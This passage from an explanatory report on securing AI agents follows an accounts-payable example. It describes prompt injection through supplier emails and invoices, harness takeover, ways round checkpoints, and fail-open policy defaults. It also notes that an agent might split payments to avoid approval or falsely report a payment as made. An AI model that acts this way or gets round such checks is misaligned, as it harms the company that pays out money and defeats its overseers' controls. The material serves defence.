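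Some members of the working group had doubts. At a meeting in June, Yaron Sheffer supported taking on the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to IETF minutes. He wanted it to explain how the workload standards and OAuth work together for authorisation. In July, another participant opposed adoption at that stage because he thought the draft conflated definitions, and a third doubted that every agent is a workload. In September, participants on the group's mailing list were still discussing how to tie an OAuth permission to the exact arguments of a tool call, such as the supplier and amount in a payment. A company that wants to restrict permissions this way today has to build part of the system itself.

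NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. NIST took comments until 2 April on how to identify agents, authorise them and audit their actions (NIST, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's listing for the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

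The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still lists the draft project description as a later step. NIST's blog post recommends that companies use the existing standards in the meantime, with short-lived, narrowly limited tokens.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

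Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to any credential. A credential broker, such as the supervisor in Nvidia's OpenShell, keeps credentials from the model by storing them outside the agent's environment and adding the right one to each approved request.

A broker keeps credentials secret, but a manipulated agent can still misuse them. If the agent requests a payment that the broker's policy allows, the broker will add the credential. Agents may also find secrets that nobody meant to give them. NIST warns that passwords and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may use an abandoned credential to gain more access.

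Agents can also obtain secrets by asking users for them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that prompts the user for more information during a task. An injected instruction might trigger a prompt for the clerk's password. Under the protocol, developers should not use elicitation for sensitive information, but the company can rely on that rule only if the harness blocks such requests.

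A broker is also a valuable target because it holds many credentials. If an outside platform runs the broker, OpenAI considers the platform responsible for protecting the credentials and the customer responsible for limiting the access they give. The 2025 theft of customers' credentials from the sales chatbot Drift showed the importance of both responsibilities.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift belonged to the software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. According to Salesloft, the investigation found that an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

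Google's threat intelligence group reported that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use.

Cloudflare, an internet services company, was one of the affected customers. It found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data, which people had included in support requests. Cloudflare saw no sign that anyone had misused the tokens, but replaced them all.

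The stolen tokens worked without the chatbot, so the attacker didn't need to deceive it, and switching Drift off would not have ended the theft. Shorter-lived access tokens might not have ended it either, because OAuth often pairs them with refresh tokens, which a program or a thief can use to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Tying tokens to a private key helps only if the thief can't reach the key. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss in any case by limiting how many customer records each token could read.

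In the worked example, a thief with a standing login to the payment system could make up to €600,000 in payments under the daily cap if the login stayed valid for twelve days after the theft. The credential in the table allows only one payment of €4,000 to one supplier within five minutes. This limit helps only if the company protects the authorisation server, because an attacker who controls that server can issue new credentials at will.

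### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Stopping an agent ends the running program, while revoking its authority makes its credentials invalid. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because doing one does not accomplish the other. A credential the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops. An agent whose credentials have been revoked can keep doing work that needs no new permission, such as processing data it has already read. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) also lists the two separately, and requires both a manual kill switch that works in under a second and a way to invalidate all of an agent's sessions.

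When the accounts-payable agent needs both, the company can follow this order:

1. Block new credentials for the affected task or agent, so that the harness can't replace the ones about to be revoked.
2. Stop the running task, its sub-agents and any jobs they have queued.
3. Revoke the task token and every credential and session issued from it, and notify each system that accepts them.
4. Confirm that the authority has gone, for example by checking that the payment system refuses one of the old credentials.
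5. Review the lasting effects, including submitted payments, requested register changes and saved notes, and repair what can be repaired.
6. Fix the cause, then restart the agent with new credentials.

The first three steps follow OpenAI's guidance on suspension. If someone has stolen a credential, the company should revoke it immediately, before stopping the agent, because the thief can use it from another machine. OpenAI also advises revoking the narrowest authority that will contain the problem. If one invoice has misled the agent, staff can cancel that task and let work on other invoices continue, as long as the agent has no shared memory that could spread the problem.

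How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the payment system checks credentials. It can verify a signed token by itself, which is fast, but it may then accept a revoked token until the token expires. Or it can check each token with the authorisation server, so that revocation applies to the next request, but this adds a delay and makes every payment depend on that server being available.

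Kasselman and colleagues describe a third method, in which systems subscribe to notices about revoked sessions and raised risk levels. Subscribing is optional under the draft, but a system that receives a notice must stop using any cached permission the notice affects. For payments, asking the server each time seems worth the delay. Read-only look-ups can rely on a five-minute expiry if the company accepts that some data could leak in that time.

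### The audit record

To investigate a payment, the company has to be able to follow it back to the person or system that started the task. The record for the €4,000 invoice might contain:

| Link | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| User | The clerk who signed in and started the task | Login service |
| Agent | The agent's identifier, its runtime and software version, and the result of the identity check | Provisioning service |
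| Task | Task 71904: settle one invoice against order 5513 | Task service |
| Decision | Payment of €4,000 requested at 10:01 and allowed, with the policy version and any approval | Authorisation server and payment system |
| Effect | Payment number, amount, receiving account and final status | Payment system |
| Withdrawal | When the credential expired or someone revoked it, and why | Authorisation server |

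Every log entry carries the task number, so an investigator can join logs from different systems. Each sub-agent that took part needs its own entry naming its parent agent. The company must also be able to detect any later change to the log, as Kasselman and colleagues require.

Their minimum list covers the requested action and the decision, but not the result. OpenAI adds the result and its material effect, which lets investigators distinguish a blocked attempt from a completed payment. Evidence of the effect should come from the payment system's records, because an agent can report that it paid an invoice when the payment failed.

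The record contains sensitive material, so Kasselman and colleagues advise logging a token's identifier or hash (a short fingerprint computed from it) instead of the whole token. OpenAI recommends recording references and decision details rather than every prompt and document. The company could store the invoice's number and a hash of the file, so that an investigator could later confirm that the archived invoice is the one the agent read.

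## Placing checkpoints between the agent's reasoning and backend systems

A credential for one €4,000 payment shows that the accounts-payable agent may request that payment, but not whether the request is still safe after everything the agent has read during the task. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a Slack login to post a meeting summary, but the same login becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document or added outsiders to the conversation. Conventional access control treats both cases alike because it checks only whether the login may reach Slack.

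A checkpoint can evaluate each step in light of the earlier ones. The designer has to choose where to put checkpoints in the agent's loop and which software enforces their decisions.

### Eight points in the agent's loop

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) names eight points where a company can attach a rule. It belongs to the Agent Governance Toolkit, which also contains the protection rings described earlier. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reported on ACS in early June. ACS is in public preview, so details may change.

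| Point | What a rule can examine | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent start-up | Configuration and environment | The whole session |
| Input | The request that starts the task | Any work on the request |
| Before a model call | The full context and the tool descriptions | The model receiving that context, for example with another supplier's prices in it |
| After a model call | The model's response | The harness acting on the response |
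| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | The call and its effect on the backend system |
| After a tool call | The tool's result | The result entering the model's context |
| Output | The final response | The response leaving the agent |
| Agent shutdown | A summary of the session | No past action, though a rule can report unfinished work |

The accounts-payable agent's input is the company's own standing instruction. The supplier's email arrives later, as the result of a tool call, so a filter that checks only the input for malicious instructions would never examine it. The company needs a filter after each tool call that returns outside text.

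When an agent makes a payment through a tool call, the check before the call is the last one that can stop it. A check after the call can keep the payment system's reply from reaching the model, but the money has already been sent.

Placing rules at every point requires many checks. Suppose each invoice has its own session, with eight tool calls and nine model calls, the last of which produces the closing statement. Each invoice would need two checks for each tool call, two for each model call and one at each of the other four points, for a total of 38. At 2,000 invoices a month, the company would run 76,000 checks a month.

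A separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Standard, has hooks that include storing a memory and calling a sub-agent, according to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*. Microsoft's ACS has no separate points for these, so a harness would have to treat them as tool calls to have them checked.

### One payment call, step by step

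ACS is the policy decision point and the harness is the policy enforcement point. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the documentation for the core software, describes ACS as stateless. It keeps nothing between checks, so the harness must supply the relevant history each time.

Suppose the agent wants to pay €4,000 to supplier 208 against order 5513:

1. **Interception.** The harness holds the call and assembles a snapshot. It contains the proposed call, the task, the clerk's identity, the earlier tool calls, any approvals and the labels on data the agent has read.
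2. **Canonical input.** ACS arranges this material in a standard form. The form identifies the interception point, the item under examination (here, the payment's arguments) and the tool, and it includes the snapshot. Because the form is always the same, a company can use one rule with harnesses written in different programming languages.
3. **Evidence.** ACS can call other services and add their answers to the input. One service might compare the invoice with the order and delivery record, and another might fetch the day's payment totals from the payment system. A classifier or language model can also supply evidence.
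4. **Policy.** A policy engine applies the company's rule to the completed input.
5. **Verdict.** ACS returns one of five results: allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. "Warn" lets the call proceed but records a warning. "Escalate" sends it for approval, and the harness must block it if no approval system is available.
6. **Enforcement.** The harness carries out the verdict. If it is "allow", the harness obtains the payment credential and sends the request.

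"Transform" replaces part of the call before it runs. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, a rule removes a tracking code from an email before the email tool sends it. For the accounts-payable agent, a transform could replace the model's payment reference with the invoice number. Using a transform to reduce an excessive payment amount would be unwise, because the company would then make a payment nobody had requested.

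The rule for the payment tool could look like this:

```
verdict = DENY

if the tool is "submit payment"
   and the supplier and order belong to this task
   and the amount is a positive number of euros
   and the invoice, order and delivery record agree
   and supplier's total today + amount <= 10,000
   and total of all payments today + amount <= 50,000:

       if amount <= 5,000 or staff approved this exact call:
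           verdict = ALLOW
       else:
           verdict = ESCALATE

if any value is missing, or any step fails or times out:
    verdict = DENY
```

The rule tests the caps before the approval threshold, so staff don't have to consider payments that the caps would block anyway. It requires a positive amount because a negative one would lower the day's total and make room for more payments.

### When the check itself fails

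A checkpoint fails closed if an error in the check blocks the action. Microsoft's tutorial demonstrates this by deliberately misconfiguring ACS to read the tool's name from a field that doesn't exist. ACS denies the call and returns a reason code reserved for its own failures.

Failing closed makes the agent depend on every service the check uses. If the service that compares invoices with orders went down for two hours, about six of the month's 2,000 invoices would have to wait, assuming they arrive evenly. That delay would do little harm in accounts payable, but a similar one could be serious for an agent that handles urgent medical requests.

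A checkpoint can fail closed and still allow actions its designer never considered. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a May draft specification for another part of the toolkit, requires the engine to deny an action after an unexpected error. But it sets the default action to "allow" when no rule applies, and treats a condition about a missing field as false rather than as an error.

Suppose the company's only rule under this draft denies payments whose "amount" exceeds €5,000, and an update to the payment tool renames that field "total". The condition is then always false, so no rule applies and the engine allows a €40,000 payment without raising an error. The pseudocode above would deny the payment because it denies by default and requires every value to be present.

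The May draft has other permissive settings that an administrator could overlook. An empty list of allowed tools permits every tool. If all the external policy engines report errors, the draft's evaluation rules apply the default action, but its section on failures requires denial when there is an error communicating with them. Implementers must resolve this conflict, and for payments the safe choice is denial.

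### Harness, gateway or backend

The same rule can run in the harness, in a separate program that the agent's requests must pass through, or in the backend system. The separate program is a sidecar if it runs beside one agent, and is usually called a gateway if it serves several.

| Place | What it can examine | How someone could bypass it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The context, the model's response and all earlier calls | Running a script that contacts other systems directly, or taking over the harness | Usually under a millisecond for fixed rules |
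| Sidecar or gateway | Requests that pass through it, plus any history the harness supplies | Finding another network route, or supplying false history | The same check, plus a short trip between programs |
| Backend system | The final request, its own records and requests from every source | Taking over the backend or an administrator's account | Little, if the check is part of the transaction |

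The harness has the fullest record of why the agent is making a payment, but it also runs closest to the material an attacker controls. In the earlier example of a malicious invoice file, the attacker's code took over the harness and could then have ignored every verdict.

A sidecar keeps running if that happens, and in the design by Tran and colleagues, the agents can't alter its policies. The banking industry body BIAN proposes a similar separation in its Agent Governance Protocol, where a separate server checks the agent's permission, the policy and any required approval. The action runs only if all three checks pass. Both designs rely on the network to block other routes to the tools.

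Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends enforcement in the harness for tool calls and in the network for the traffic they cause. It also argues that preventive checks must run before an action rather than alongside it. An agent can read a database table and post it to an outside server before a monitor designed for human speed has finished collecting its sample.

Running the check first usually delays the call only slightly. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), which describes a design for signed tool calls, reports delays of less than a millisecond for local calls when the check doesn't use a language model. A check that used one added 150 to 500 milliseconds. For the accounts-payable agent's 16,000 monthly calls, the total delay would be at most 16 seconds a month with fixed rules, or 40 to 133 minutes with a language model. Neither delay would matter much for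 invoices, but half a second per call could make a customer-facing agent feel slow.

### Why the backend still needs its own limits

Requests can reach the payment system without passing through the agent's harness or gateway. The thief who stole Drift's tokens used them without going through the chatbot. Clerks and other agents may also submit payments, and only the payment system has the total from all sources.

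If the company runs two copies of the accounts-payable agent and each harness keeps its own count, each harness could allow €50,000 a day. The two agents could then pay a total of €100,000 a day without either one breaking its rule.

Even one shared total can fail if two requests arrive at the same moment. Suppose a supplier with a daily cap of €10,000 has already received €4,800 today, and the agent submits two more payments of €4,800. Each check reads the total before the other payment is recorded, calculates €9,600 and allows the payment, so the supplier receives €14,400. To prevent this, the payment system must test the cap and reserve the amount in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.

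The backend should also verify which agent sent a request. According to Google, agents in many multi-agent systems share database connections, and nothing proves which agent wrote a given record. Google recommends that each agent sign every change with its own key and that the database verify the signature before saving the change. The signature only identifies the agent, so the database still needs a separate rule to reject an excessive amount.

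The payment system can't replace the check in the harness because it has little information about the agent's reasons. If an injected instruction prompted the agent to pay a genuine invoice three weeks early, the payment system would find a valid supplier, order and amount. A check in the harness could detect that an untrusted email had influenced the request.

### Fixed rules and judgement by a model

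Every test in the payment rule above is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same answer. Some questions don't fit such tests. For example, an agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be doing its job or leaking the document.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) uses this example to argue for two layers of defence. In the first, policy engines outside the model compare each proposed action with fixed rules. One sample rule blocks purchases over $500 and requires the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Another stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves.

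The second layer uses AI models. Developers can train the agent's own model on examples of attacks, or use a smaller guard model to check inputs and outputs for signs of attack. A model can also estimate how likely the agent's plan is to end badly. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, a short summary of the same work, call the approach an "aspirational framework", so it describes Google's direction and is weak evidence of what its products did at the time.

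Fixed rules are easier to test. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a newer Google example, in which a check blocks a request to ignore safety instructions and issue a $10,000 refund. Google recommends rerunning automated tests of such safeguards after any change to the prompt or model. A company can do the same with its €5,000 threshold and expect identical results each time.

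Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that complete policies are hard to write for agents with many possible actions, and that a rule may block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one in a situation its writers didn't foresee. Models can handle more of these situations, but new attacks can fool them and their failures are hard to predict. Díaz and colleagues consider models inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

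Google has since added a model-based check to its agent platform. The check compares proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. The university was announcing its own researcher's achievement and gave no error rates.

Tran and colleagues propose a sidecar that sends clear-cut requests to a fixed-rule engine and context-dependent requests to a model-based one, using criteria such as the type of action and the sensitivity of the data. Using only one engine per request saves time and money, but a request sent to the wrong engine misses the check it needed. They haven't tested the design, and they list accurate routing as an open problem. For payments, the company can avoid this problem by always running the fixed rules, which take less than a millisecond.

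An attacker may also manipulate the information that the checking model receives. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Cloudflare makes the same point about inferring an agent's intent from text. If the model that judges a payment reads the supplier's email, hidden text in the email can manipulate that model too. Giving the model only the proposed payment and the matching records reduces this exposure, but it might then miss a warning sign in the email's wording.

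The safest way to combine the two is to let a model make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. With "deny" as the strictest verdict, followed by "escalate" and then "allow", the combined verdict is:

V = strictest(V_fixed, V_model)

Rajagopalan and Rao apply the same principle to optional checks in their system. An attacker who fools the model can then obtain only payments that the fixed rules already allow. The model can still stop legitimate payments.

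### Tying a verdict to one exact call

Suppose the check allows a payment of €4,000, and faulty code in the harness then changes the amount to €4,900 or sends the request twice. The verdict was correct for the call the check examined, but the payment system receives something else.

The single-use payment credential described earlier prevents this if the authorisation server issues it only after an "allow" verdict and only for the exact values the check examined.

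Many tools don't accept such detailed credentials. For these, the checkpoint can issue a signed receipt that the tool verifies before acting. *CCS Receipt and Binding Specification* (2026) proposes a receipt that records the verdict together with the exact request, configuration, circumstances and rules that produced it. A related proposal, *CCS Runtime Verification Receipt* (2026), ties the receipt to nine items:

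- the exact bytes of the request and of the response;
- the action and its parameters;
- the circumstances in which the software was running;
- the issuer of the receipt and its intended recipient;
- a number that can be used only once, and a period of validity.

Both documents are individual proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not standards. The bytes must match exactly, so the harness and the payment tool must agree on one way of writing each value. For example, "4000" and "4000.00" are the same amount but produce different signatures.

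Rajagopalan and Rao go further and have the caller sign every request. If K is the caller's secret key and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the signature is:

MAC = Sign(K, Args ‖ Policy)

The signature covers the call's arguments and the identifier of the policy that governs it. It also covers a sequence number that rises with each call. When the payment tool receives the request, a checkpoint attached to the tool does the following:

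1. It verifies the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the amount. It also rejects a sequence number it has already processed.
2. It confirms that the request names the right policy, so an attacker can't substitute a weaker one.
3. It combines the caller's policy with the payment tool's own policy and applies the result.

When the agent's policy and the tool's policy differ, the combined policy keeps the stricter term. If the agent's policy allows payments up to €5,000 and the tool's allows up to €10,000, the limit is €5,000. If either policy bans an action, the combined policy bans it too.

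The system can also enforce the order of steps. When a tool finishes its work, it signs a confirmation, which Rajagopalan and Rao call an attestation. The company could require one from the service that matches invoices with orders and deliveries before allowing the next step. A hijacked harness could falsely report that the matching was done, but it couldn't produce the attestation.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and stopped no legitimate operation. The tests included recreations of two attacks on real products, OpenAI's Atlas browser and a GitHub connector. The cases come from 11 attack patterns in 18 versions, repeated across different agent frameworks, so they are less varied than 174 distinct cases would be. Rajagopalan and Rao also chose the tests themselves, and one of the two works for MACAW Security.

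Their guarantees assume that the checkpoints run correctly and that the central services holding keys and policies are secure. The company has to supply the policies, and a missing policy adds no restrictions, which is as dangerous as allowing by default. A manipulated agent can also sign a fraudulent payment with its own valid key. The signature is correct, so whether the payment goes through depends on the policy.

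### Payments that pass one at a time

A supplier can exploit a limit that applies to each payment separately. Suppose the company orders €24,000 of goods to be delivered in parts. The supplier sends nothing, but an outside carrier enters false delivery records. A single invoice for €24,000 would need approval and exceed the supplier's daily cap. The supplier therefore sends five invoices of €4,800, each for one part of the order.

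Every payment is below €5,000. If all five invoices arrive on the same day, the third payment would raise the supplier's total to €14,400, so the €10,000 cap stops it. The supplier can avoid the cap by spreading the invoices over three days:

| Day | Payments | Supplier's total that day | Paid on the false claim so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × €4,800 | €9,600 | €9,600 |
| 2 | 2 × €4,800 | €9,600 | €19,200 |
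| 3 | 1 × €4,800 | €4,800 | €24,000 |

All the checks work as designed, and the company loses the full amount.

*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto et al., 2026) describes the general problem, in which individually permitted actions together break a rule about the whole sequence, which the paper calls a trajectory. In one example, an agent managing a 5G mobile network gradually lowers the priority of capacity reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but the network ends up missing a required recovery time. In another, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, but together they break a rule on total observation time.

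Neither example involves an attacker. The accounts-payable agent could do something similar with a genuine €6,000 invoice and an instruction to pay suppliers promptly. It might learn that large payments wait for approval and submit two payments of €3,000 instead.

A trajectory check adds earlier actions to the calculation. For the false claim, the company could require approval when the proposed payment a, plus all earlier payments p₁ to pₙ against the same order, exceeds €5,000:

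a + p₁ + … + pₙ > 5,000

The first €4,800 still goes out. The second payment would bring the order's total to €9,600, so it needs approval no matter how many days have passed. If staff then discover the fraud, the loss is €4,800 instead of €24,000. The same rule also catches the two €3,000 payments.

### The cost of checking whole trajectories

A dishonest supplier could still spread the claim over several small orders. To catch this, the company could add up all payments to each supplier over 30 days, but an honest supplier that bills €1,500 a week would then pass €5,000 with its fourth invoice, and staff would have to approve a routine payment. Adding up payments by order instead causes fewer needless approvals but misses more ways of splitting a claim.

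Trajectory checks also need a reliable history, which ACS does not keep. If the harness supplied only the current session, the checks would miss yesterday's payments. An attacker who hijacked the harness could also leave them out deliberately. The payment totals should therefore come from the payment system, and the company must keep them for as long as an order remains open.

Microsoft's May draft limits an agent to 10 tool calls per request by default. This limit would stop a runaway loop but not the five false invoices, because each needs only the usual eight calls.

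The check may also come too late to undo earlier steps. mosiddi describes a feature of Microsoft's toolkit that runs actions to reverse the completed steps if the last step in a series fails. That works for a draft or a database entry, but the company can't recall a bank transfer the same way, so a trajectory check on payments has to run before each payment.

The hardest burden to estimate is the work of writing the rules. Lotfi and colleagues point out that language models can translate written policies into formal rules, but with no guarantee that the rules are complete or faithful. Monitors that learn from past behaviour give only probabilities. Existing systems can enforce handwritten rules about sequences, but only for single agents, and they won't detect forbidden sequences that no rule covers. The paper sets out research problems and doesn't test a solution.

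A few handwritten rules about orders and suppliers may be enough for accounts payable, since companies already know many of the ways people split invoices. An agent with more varied work can carry out more sequences of actions, so handwritten rules will cover a smaller share of them.

### What wrong refusals cost

Strict checks also stop legitimate work. Suppose a model-based check examines every tool call and wrongly blocks 1% of them. An invoice goes through without interruption only if all eight calls pass. If the errors are independent, the share of invoices with at least one wrong block is:

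1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

About 7.7% of the 2,000 monthly invoices, or some 155, are interrupted. If staff need ten minutes to sort out each one, that takes about 26 hours a month.

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because an unusual invoice may trigger several wrong blocks. The check wrongly blocks 160 of the 16,000 monthly calls. If it blocked all eight calls on each affected invoice, only 20 invoices would be affected, the fewest possible. Even then, the same suppliers might have their invoices delayed month after month.

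Adding more model-based checks makes the problem worse. The same 1% error rate at all 38 points in an invoice's session would interrupt nearly 32% of invoices, or about 635 a month. Improving the model helps. An error rate of 0.1% on the eight tool calls would interrupt about 16 invoices a month. However, a company that lowers the error rate by making the check more lenient will probably let more attacks through.

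The company can instead use fixed rules for the seven look-ups and add the model-based check only to the payment. At the original 1% error rate, the check would wrongly stop 20 invoices a month, which staff could sort out in less than four hours.

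## Deciding which transactions need separate approval

The checkpoint in front of the payment system can send a payment for approval instead of allowing or denying it. The company must decide which transactions need approval and who may give it. Businesses faced the same problem long before they had AI agents, and they usually solved it by dividing the steps of each transaction among several people.

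### The Clark–Wilson model

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper that turned this practice into a model for computer systems. They argued that earlier research had focused on the military's need for secrecy and neglected integrity, which businesses need. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which covers a meeting held that October, summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

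A well-formed transaction changes records only in ways that keep them valid. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who reduces the cash balance must also make a matching entry in another account. Under the Clark–Wilson model, users can change protected records only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which records. One of these programs must check an invoice from outside before it becomes a protected record.

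Programs can keep records consistent with each other, but they can't confirm that a delivery took place. Separation of duties addresses that gap by giving no one control of a whole transaction. Clark and Wilson's example is a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who controls all four can order from a fictitious company and pay it. If a different person handles each step, the same fraud requires a conspiracy.

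*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) proposes a software mechanism that enforces separation of duties much as paper controls do. Just as a paper voucher collects a signature at each step, the mechanism records who completed each step, so the system can stop the same person from both preparing and approving a payment.

### Dividing the accounts-payable process

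The company in the worked example could divide a purchase like this:

| Step | Who completes it | What the agent could do if it controlled this step too |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Purchasing staff | Create an order to fit a false invoice |
| Receipt | The company's warehouse | Confirm goods that never arrived |
| Invoice matching | A separate service with fixed rules | Report a match that it never made |
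| Payment | The agent submits it, and staff approve amounts above €5,000 | Approve its own large payments |

The division is weaker when an outside carrier records the delivery, which is how the dishonest supplier in the earlier examples got paid.

Changes to the supplier register also need separate approval. Anyone who can both change a supplier's bank details and submit payments can redirect money without altering the order or the delivery record. Staff already approve every change the agent requests, but the clerk who started the agent's task shouldn't approve these changes, and a different member of staff should approve the first large payment to the new account.

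The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building these divisions into agent systems through roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", which correspond to the coordinator, invoice reader and payment agent described earlier. An agent in one role should not be able to give itself another role's permissions.

### Whether two agents count as two parties

There are good reasons to treat an agent that checks invoices and an agent that submits payments as two parties, even if both run on the same model. Each has its own credentials, so a thief who steals one set can't complete the transaction. Each also has its own context, so if only fixed fields pass between them, an instruction hidden in an invoice reaches the first agent but not the second. The six agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and don't require the agents to run on different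 models. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well.

Separation of duties works among people because conspiracy is difficult. A dishonest clerk has to find a colleague willing to risk dismissal or prosecution, and that colleague may report the attempt. Copies of a model have no job to lose, and a document that misleads one copy will probably mislead another, so they can make the same error without communicating.

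Agents may also act together without instructions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of pricing agents at different companies, which could observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones instead of competing.

Whether two agents count as two separate approvers depends on which failure the company wants to prevent. They do if the danger is a stolen credential or an agent with too many permissions. But if the danger is a fake invoice, a second agent's review is more like the same employee reading the page twice. The company can use separate agents to divide authority, but a person should give the second opinion on a large payment, supported by a fixed rule that relies on records neither agent can change.

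### Choosing what stops for approval

An amount is the easiest trigger to enforce, but a change of bank details has no amount and can redirect every later payment. The company therefore needs several tests:

| Test | What stops | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A payment above €5,000, or one that takes the total for an order above €5,000 | Large losses and split invoices |
| Novelty | The first payment to a supplier, or an invoice more than twice that supplier's median | Invented suppliers and inflated invoices |
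| Reversibility | A transfer that the company can't cancel in the usual way | Money that is unusually hard to recover |
| Legal commitment | Any request to pay without a purchase order | Renewals and new contracts |
| Change of payee | Any new bank details, and the first payment to them | Redirected payments |

The €900 subscription renewal passes the tests for amount and change of payee, and perhaps the novelty test, but it stops because it has no purchase order. The right approver is someone with authority to sign contracts, who may not be the person who approves large invoices.

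Whether an action can be undone depends on more than the software. IMDA points out that an action may be hard to undo because it creates obligations, as a contract or a sale does. An agent can easily move a meeting it has scheduled, but it can't take back an email it has sent to an outsider.

Before its agent began handling internal IT requests, Dayos, a company that sells business automation, scored each type of request for severity and reversibility, and also for whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports savings on licences but no error rates, so the case doesn't show how safe the method is.

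The accounts-payable company could also block the agent from taking some actions at all, such as raising the daily payment cap, instead of sending them for approval. If cap increases only needed approval, a manipulated agent could request one and a tired reviewer might approve it.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched IMDA's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

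IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or creating a liability;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits set by the user, such as a maximum purchase.

Taken literally, the second item would require approval for all 2,000 of the company's monthly payments. But elsewhere IMDA describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount. The company still has to choose and justify that threshold.

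The form of approval can vary too. A reviewer can accept or reject a request for database access, but may do better to edit a complicated plan before the agent carries it out. For high-risk actions, a company can require reviewers to give a written reason for each decision. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if reviewers are unreachable or no approval policy covers it.

How long an approval lasts also matters. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, while approval of a shell command can last for the whole project. CodeBuddy can require new approval for a suspicious command even if it resembles an approved one. Permanent approval would be risky for payments, because "always pay this supplier" would also cover a later false invoice from that supplier. Each approval should therefore cover one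 exact payment, as the credential for that payment does.

A person can also approve limits in advance. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expenses and a ceiling for the total transfer. Hardware controls block anything outside those terms. This suits salaries, which change little from month to month. Supplier invoices vary more, so a monthly ceiling would leave more room for false ones.

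### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Anthropic has measured how often users approve requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August.

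A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

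Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that evaluates each proposed action, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. On these figures, requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was testing a feature of its own product. Even so, the fall within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

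Frequent prompts can also lead people to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

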